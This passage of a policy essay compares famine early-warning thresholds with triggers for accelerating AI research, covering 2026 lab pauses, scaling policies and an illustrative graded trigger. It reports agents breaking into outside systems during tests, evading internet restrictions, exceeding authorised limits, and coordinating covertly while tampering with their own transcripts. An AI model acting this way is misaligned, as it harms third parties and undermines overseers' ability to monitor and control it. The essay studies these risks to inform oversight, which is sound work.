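| Pace of progress at Anthropic, METR | About 2 times the earlier pace (October 2026) | Lagging | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

An acceleration can take months to detect. Suppose an index that has risen by 14 points a year suddenly doubles its pace, and individual models usually score within 3 points of the trend (a figure invented for this example). After three months the index is only 3.5 points above its old path, which a single good model could explain. After six months the gap is 7 points, which is much harder to dismiss. METR had a year of scores from Anthropic, and its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

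Delays before release add to this. METR's analysis included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

It is hard to tell from leading indicators how much AI has sped up research. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at list prices, but nobody outside the company can tell how much faster its research went as a result.

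### What the companies have promised to do

Anthropic has set a threshold for acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that lays out its safety commitments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version. Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
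- It can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time it gets there, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. These serious precautions could reduce the danger from a model that misbehaves during research, but neither requires Anthropic to slow down.

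An earlier version of the policy included a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. However, the change also means that the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when companies have the least time for safety work.

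Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the threshold, and outside reviewers have twice questioned its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and imprecise staff survey. In its August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It still held that view in September, when it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

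In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle the question, because it is just below 2 and its interval extends well to either side. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The true ratio is lower than 1.9 if Anthropic had an earlier, faster spell, but it could be higher if AI was already helping in 2025.

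The word "expects" strengthens Cotra's case because Anthropic does not have to wait for a measured doubling if it foresees one. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. The second condition is easier to meet. METR's guess of 80 percent is rough, but the policy requires only a plausible attribution.

OpenAI's threshold was higher and came with a stronger obligation. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined a "Critical" level of AI self-improvement, which a model would reach if it could either work as a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI was then to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company moving at twice its old pace would be far from meeting the second condition. These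 rules may have changed since, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise them.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", and its public goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Reaching these product milestones does not by itself oblige the company to take any precaution.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026

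AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. The table separates these pauses from calls for restraint and gives the main cause of each.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of stricter controls | Capability threshold |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run | Incident |
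| August | Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training tasks | Incident |
| September | OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models | Incident |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed pre-release test |
| June | Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide | Trend |
| September | OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown | Trend |
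| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down | Trend and incidents |

The first major incident was in July. OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. It later paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company also put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

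The incident may not have been the only reason. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August, before announcing that pause, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This is the clearest case of a capability threshold stopping work, but the threshold was for cyberattacks, not research. It also did not prevent a release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began to roll out the model two days later, restricting its most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers.

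In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed an incident. The median researcher's spending on agents still rose 62 percent from September to October, so the pause did not reduce OpenAI's overall use of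 them.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is the only case in the table where a test stopped a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The test seems to have worked as it should, although OpenAI already had strong reason to take such a result seriously after a summer of incidents in which agents had exceeded their limits.

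People mostly responded to the trend in AI progress by asking others to act. In June, Anthropic pointed to Claude's growing share of its work and called for a mechanism, verifiable by countries and companies, to slow or pause AI development. In September, on the same day that OpenAI published its figures on agents, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, Fortune reported.

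Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued from the trend, writing that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The Indian Express, however, presents his appeal as a response to the hacking incidents, so the essay is hard to attribute to a single cause. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

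Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported Amodei's appeal. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. The commitment has had some effect, since Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like that of employees. But Amodei published the essay during METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR estimates that the company was then improving its models at about twice its earlier pace.

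These are only a few decisions by two companies over two months, and the reasons a company gives in public may not be its only ones. The causes also overlap, because more capable agents can do more damage when they break out of a test. A steep trend may therefore lead to pauses by making incidents more likely or more serious. OpenAI's staffing is consistent with this. Its documented work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) grew by 77 percent from January to September, and the growth sped up markedly after the Hugging Face incident.

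METR's November report was a clearer test because it contained evidence of a trend and no new incident. It alarmed many people who study AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told readers he was "scared, sad, and angry", Mother Jones reports. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised new safety and security measures and a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy, but did not announce a pause.

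## Whether the lesson of famine applies to AI acceleration

In both METR's November report and FEWS NET's alert of March 2011, specialists with good data described a worrying trend, but nothing they published obliged anyone to act on it.

No published work appears to compare famine declarations with AI acceleration. Writing that covers both subjects is mostly about forecasting hunger with AI, which FEWS NET (2026) says it was doing in some form before the term became common. The case for the comparison has to be assembled from the two records, and it rests on four premises:

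1. AI progress may speed up without any single event that forces a decision.
2. A threshold that requires harm to have happened comes too late to prevent it.
3. People tend to ignore a warning if nobody has agreed beforehand what to do about it.
4. Graded triggers on leading indicators would do better than waiting for a declaration.

If all four premises are true, governments and AI companies should agree now on which measurements will trigger which precautions. There is a serious objection to each premise.

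### AI may speed up without an event that forces a decision

If each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls this the "boiling the frog" problem.

The events of 2026 look like evidence against applying the lesson of famine to AI acceleration. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and paused again in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions. If faster progress also brings more incidents, those incidents will force decisions and nobody needs a trigger.

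But those decisions were mostly about containment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI meant its roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The natural remedy is better isolation and monitoring, and a company could fix every such containment failure while its research kept accelerating. An incident also works as an alarm only if people notice it and can recover from it. Photographs of dying children forced decisions about Somalia, but only after tens of thousands of people had died.

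A LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, suggests that standards have already slipped. It lists conditions that someone in 2020 might have set for a pause, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or feigns good behaviour. According to the post, AI models have since met or nearly met all of them, and no pause followed.

Perhaps people got used to each step, as donors got used to a map of Somalia that was red every year. Or perhaps they learned that a model deceiving someone in a test is less dangerous than it would have sounded in 2020, and reasonably changed their minds. A list of triggers written in 2020, with reasons, could have shown which explanation is right, but a list written in hindsight can't, because its author already knows what happened. This is a good reason to write triggers down early, even if people later revise them.

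### A threshold that requires harm comes late

An AI rule modelled on the famine criteria would take effect only after AI had caused a set number of deaths or a set amount of damage, so it would be late, as the famine criteria are. It could also be useless against the worst outcome that Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss, a permanent loss of human control over AI, because nobody could respond once that had happened.

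The objection is that harm is the most credible evidence. A company told to slow down because of a forecast can answer that the forecast is wrong, and many forecasts about AI have been wrong.

The IPC's lower phases show that a warning level can be credible without a death count. Simon Levine of the think tank ODI Global told The Independent that Phase 3 is when you start to get worried and that Phase 5 "should never ever happen". Analysts can say this because they have watched many crises move from one phase to the next.

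Unlike with famine, nobody has watched an AI acceleration run its course, so nobody knows whether a doubled pace of progress corresponds to Phase 2 or Phase 4 of the famine scale. Any early AI trigger will have this weakness, even with better tests.

Forecasters could earn some credibility by publishing dated predictions with probabilities, so that others can count how often they come true. Without probabilities, nobody can yet say how good the Somali warnings of 2011 and 2026 were. A threshold for actual harm would still be worth keeping as a last resort, in case the early measures miss something.

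### People ignore warnings that come without an agreed response

In Somalia, counter-terrorism law and al-Shabaab also blocked aid, so an agreed plan might have failed anyway. Kenya had neither obstacle to the same degree, but its response was also late. That supports the premise, although the delay in Kenya did far less harm.

An AI company faces different obstacles. It can stop its own training run without an armed group's permission, but the fear that its competitors will carry on discourages it from doing so. AI companies have tried making promises in advance, so there is some evidence about whether such promises can hold despite that fear.

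The companies made what Holden Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will delay it until certain protections are in place. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A company with such a model would have to keep users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the model. If it couldn't do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

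Such a rule appeals partly because people can agree on it without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest a model is nearing the dangerous ability. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one aim was to create "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on protections. He writes that the commitments did not have to be ironclad to do this, as long as falling short would be embarrassing.

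Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed with similar ones. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one reason was that reaching a threshold would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Governments that expect to lose from a famine declaration have the same incentive.

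The revision also removed the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automated research. That threshold applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company promised to explain at that point how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only the higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. When a change arrives gradually, losing the lower threshold may matter as much as losing the pledge.

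In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many specific commitments, and with them the principle of not going ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

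Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work through regulation, and that political support for slowing AI was much weaker than he had hoped. His 2024 paper supports the first claim. In it he warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and described an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals were catching up. Williams and Freund came to see the new version more favourably because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise nobody would keep. But they note that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

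OCHA's drought trigger for Somalia held up better in 2020, even though the crisis was not the one it was designed for. This may be because donors had already set the money aside, so releasing it cost nobody anything new. A company that pauses AI development when a trigger is met loses income and perhaps its lead, and it usually decides for itself whether the trigger has been met. An agreed response therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. Whoever carries it out also has to be able to absorb the losses, or somebody else has to be able to enforce it.

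Some people reject conditional plans altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty built on if-then commitments, which prompted the question of whether this meant racing "to the brink" and hoping to stop there. That is a strong objection to a single trigger set just below the point of danger, but a weaker one to a series of triggers that begins much earlier. Such a series still assumes that countries will be able to stop when the last trigger is met.

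### Graded triggers on leading indicators would do better

A graded plan, like the phased one for the Somali warnings, suits uncertainty better than a single all-or-nothing threshold. But AI indicators easily become unreliable.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and lists the ways each could fail. Models can score near the maximum on a test, which then no longer separates good models from better ones. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored near the maximum on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Answers can leak into training data, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Companies can publish only the results that flatter them. A company has a further reason to be selective about what it measures if a bad result would halt its work.

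They recommend reading the measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes research decisions while reviewers also find more faults in its work, the combination is more alarming than either change alone, and harder to fake. Planners can also decide in advance what happens when a measure stops working. A broken or missing measure should start an outside review, since it would be perverse to relax because models had become too good for METR's time horizon to measure.

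Hunger indicators can fail as well. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that the dismantling of USAID shut down FEWS NET and severely disrupted the IPC's data-gathering. FEWS NET, the world's best-known famine warning system, was producing monthly estimates again by June 2026.

False alarms are a harder problem for AI than for famine. If a donor sends cash to poor Somali farmers and the rains turn out well, the farmers still needed the money. A false alarm that stopped AI research would delay medical treatments and other benefits, and might let a less careful developer take the lead. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Bailey's break-even calculation for drought doesn't resolve the problem for AI, because nobody can confidently estimate the cost of early action or of a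 late response.

That uncertainty is a reason not to adopt a plan that starts with a pause. It is a much weaker reason to oppose compulsory reporting or outside audits, which are much less burdensome than a pause and would produce some of the missing numbers.

Karnofsky (2024) raises another objection that applies directly to slow-onset crises. He thinks if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents. For the second kind, he suggests, it may be best to notice a dangerous pattern and react. However, he is concerned with risks that are too hard to anticipate. People can already measure the pace of AI research, though badly, so it is a better candidate for a trigger than the gradual spread of AI-written propaganda, for example.

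### Where the comparison breaks down

Everyone agrees that famine is bad and that food, medicine and money reduce it, but there is no such agreement about faster AI progress. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a very small survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk and 11 did not.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes OpenAI and Anthropic staff, expect an "intelligence explosion" to bring benefits forward by years or decades. They use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They also fear that it would leave society too little time to adapt, weaken human oversight, and let one state or company overpower the rest. People who share these fears propose remedies ranging from better reporting to a worldwide halt. An AI trigger can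 therefore more easily commit people to investigate and prepare than to adopt a particular remedy.

The Somali drought was also unintended, whereas AI companies are trying to automate their research and competing to do it first. In this respect AI acceleration is closer to a famine that one side in a war causes on purpose, which is the kind famine analysts are weakest at handling. *Famine Early Warning and Information Systems in Conflict Settings*, from Tufts University, calls discussion of "intent" political kryptonite.

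The companies also hold the data on how much research AI does inside them, so outsiders have to ask them for it. FSNAU, by contrast, could send its own teams to weigh children, at least where armed groups let them in. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that developers use their newest systems internally first, and that existing reporting laws either cover this use poorly or do not specify which indicators to report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that there are no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains.

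Finally, famines end. The rains come back, a harvest comes in, and the death rate falls even where the response was poor. AI progress might instead feed on itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues model what could happen once AI does all AI research. If A is the quality of AI software, its growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better software amounts to more researchers, so A is both an input to research and its output. If λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if it is smaller, progress slows down.

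They use estimates by Ho and Whitfill that average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6, and within about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

The result is fragile, partly because it assumes complete automation and no shortage of computing power or data. In two of the three areas of AI research that Ho and Whitfill studied, the margin of error includes values at which progress would slow down. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, which may have made researchers look more productive than they were. And the formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies infinite progress in a finite time.

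*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same balance as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. On this account, progress becomes self-amplifying when feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. If that is right, a trigger based only on what models can do might miss the change. The trigger would also need to measure how much each improvement speeds up the next.

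Uncertainty about the harm and the remedy makes a costly automatic response harder to defend for AI acceleration than for famine. But delay is also more dangerous, because acceleration may compound, and people who respond late may face a faster process than the one they assessed.

### Where people have proposed to put the trigger

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to agree in advance on a "trigger point" that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Their example is when AI has automated 50 percent of machine learning researchers' labour.

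Whether Anthropic has reached the 50 percent trigger point depends on the definition. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. In August it "led" 26 percent of research work and at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Depending on the measure, Anthropic was well past 50 percent or about halfway there. Without an agreed method of measurement, people would dispute whether anyone had reached the trigger point.

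*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, decide whether AI has crossed the threshold. The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month when that happened and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on matters such as the spread of AI, safety research and the protection of democracy.

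The benchmarks and panel resemble the IPC's thresholds and Famine Review Committee, but the plan also specifies what action follows. It would give a gradual change a date that politicians could not easily overlook. But a month is little time to negotiate treaties, so most of the drafting would have to be done beforehand. The United States might also refuse to pause if it thought its lead was short. And a famous threshold could encourage people to put off acting until it was reached, as donors in 2011 waited for the word "famine".

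Chan, Winter and colleagues do not propose a number, and they admit that defining when an intelligence explosion has begun is tricky. They want governments to prepare responses and activate them as evidence emerges. Their suggestions include standard reports on how much research AI does, independent auditors inside companies, limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. This is sensible preparation, but someone would still have to decide what evidence activates which response.

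### The cost of delay

A trigger also has to allow for the time people need to respond. If a measure doubles every D months and it takes L months to act, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Suppose the measure being tracked doubles every four months, and it takes five months to assess the evidence and convene the people who must decide. The measure grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4, before anyone acts, so the trigger must be set at about 42 percent of the level at which action is needed.

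A five-month delay is not a pessimistic assumption. METR's study of Anthropic took nearly three months from start to publication, which would leave a little over two months to bring governments or companies together. Relying on company reports could take much longer. Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months, so if its models crossed a threshold just after one report, outsiders might wait six months for the next. If the total delay were 11 months, the trigger would have to be set at 15 percent.

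The doubling time matters just as much. In the table the delay is always five months.

| Doubling time | Example | Growth before anyone acts | Where the trigger must sit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | METR's time horizon, older trend | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 4.5 months | Efficiency of training AI models | 2.2 times | 46% |
| 4 months | The example above | 2.4 times | 42% |
| 3 months | METR's time horizon since 2024, by its January 2026 figures | 3.2 times | 31% |
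| 2 months | Hypothetical further acceleration | 5.7 times | 18% |

Nobody will know the doubling time exactly. Suppose officials set the trigger at 42 percent of the critical level. If the measure doubles every three months, it reaches the critical level more than a month before they are ready. If it doubles every seven months, they are ready almost four months early, and critics will call the trigger a false alarm in the meantime.

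The same arithmetic applies to famine. In the invented district where the death rate doubled every 60 days, the classification was published 83 days after the rate crossed the threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day. By then the true rate was about 5.2.

A percentage share needs a different calculation because it can't keep doubling. If the share of research that Claude leads followed an S-shaped curve from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, it would reach 50 percent in about October, five months after being at only about 5 percent. A curve through two points is a poor forecast, but it shows how little warning a 50 percent trigger might give on a measure that rises this fast.

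Preparation is the best way to avoid setting a trigger so low. If auditors already have access, a panel exists and governments have agreed on their powers, the delay might fall from five months to two. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger could then be set at 71 percent instead of 42. People would have better evidence by that point, and there would be fewer false alarms. Preparation offered aid agencies in the Horn of Africa the same gain.

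### An illustrative graded trigger

The following plan is invented for illustration. It mainly tracks the length of research task that AI agents complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Outside auditors choose the tasks from real, unpublished work inside the companies. Suppose governments decide that strong safeguards must be in force by the time agents reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If task length doubles every four months and safeguards take effect five months after preparation begins, preparation has to begin when agents reach 67 hours, or 42 percent of the 160-hour limit.

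| Level | Condition | Who confirms it | What starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Agents reach 16 hours, or a measure breaks, or a company withholds it | Auditors inside the companies | Monthly confidential reports to governments; lawyers draft possible limits; companies rehearse a pause |
| Prepare | Agents reach 67 hours, and either progress has doubled its earlier pace or reviewers are missing more faults in AI-written work | A standing panel of independent experts, who publish their reasons | Governments convene; companies stop widening what AI may do without human approval and test their safeguards |
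| Act | Agents reach 160 hours, or the panel expects this within a month | The same panel | Limits on computing power for automated research at any company that fails the safeguard tests; the limits lapse after 60 days unless governments renew them |

A false alarm would waste some staff time at the first level and slow some projects at the second. A false alarm at the third could be very expensive, so the limits expire by default and apply only to companies that fail the tests.

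When the plan is applied to 2026, its weakest point is that the choice of tasks could move the start of the first level by a year or more. The best model had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tests by the spring, but agents were still at around two or three hours on OpenAI's real research tasks in October. The rule about broken measures would have helped, because METR's notice about unreliable results would have started the first level by itself.

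A company could also keep its best model away from the auditors, so they would need the kind of access employees have. The 160-hour threshold is arbitrary, since nobody has shown that danger begins when AI can do a month of research rather than a week or a year. The panel should be free to change the figure, but it should have to publish its reasons before raising it. Otherwise it could raise the threshold each time a company came close.

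The 67 hours would need regular revision too. If the doubling time fell to three months, preparation would have to begin at 50 hours.
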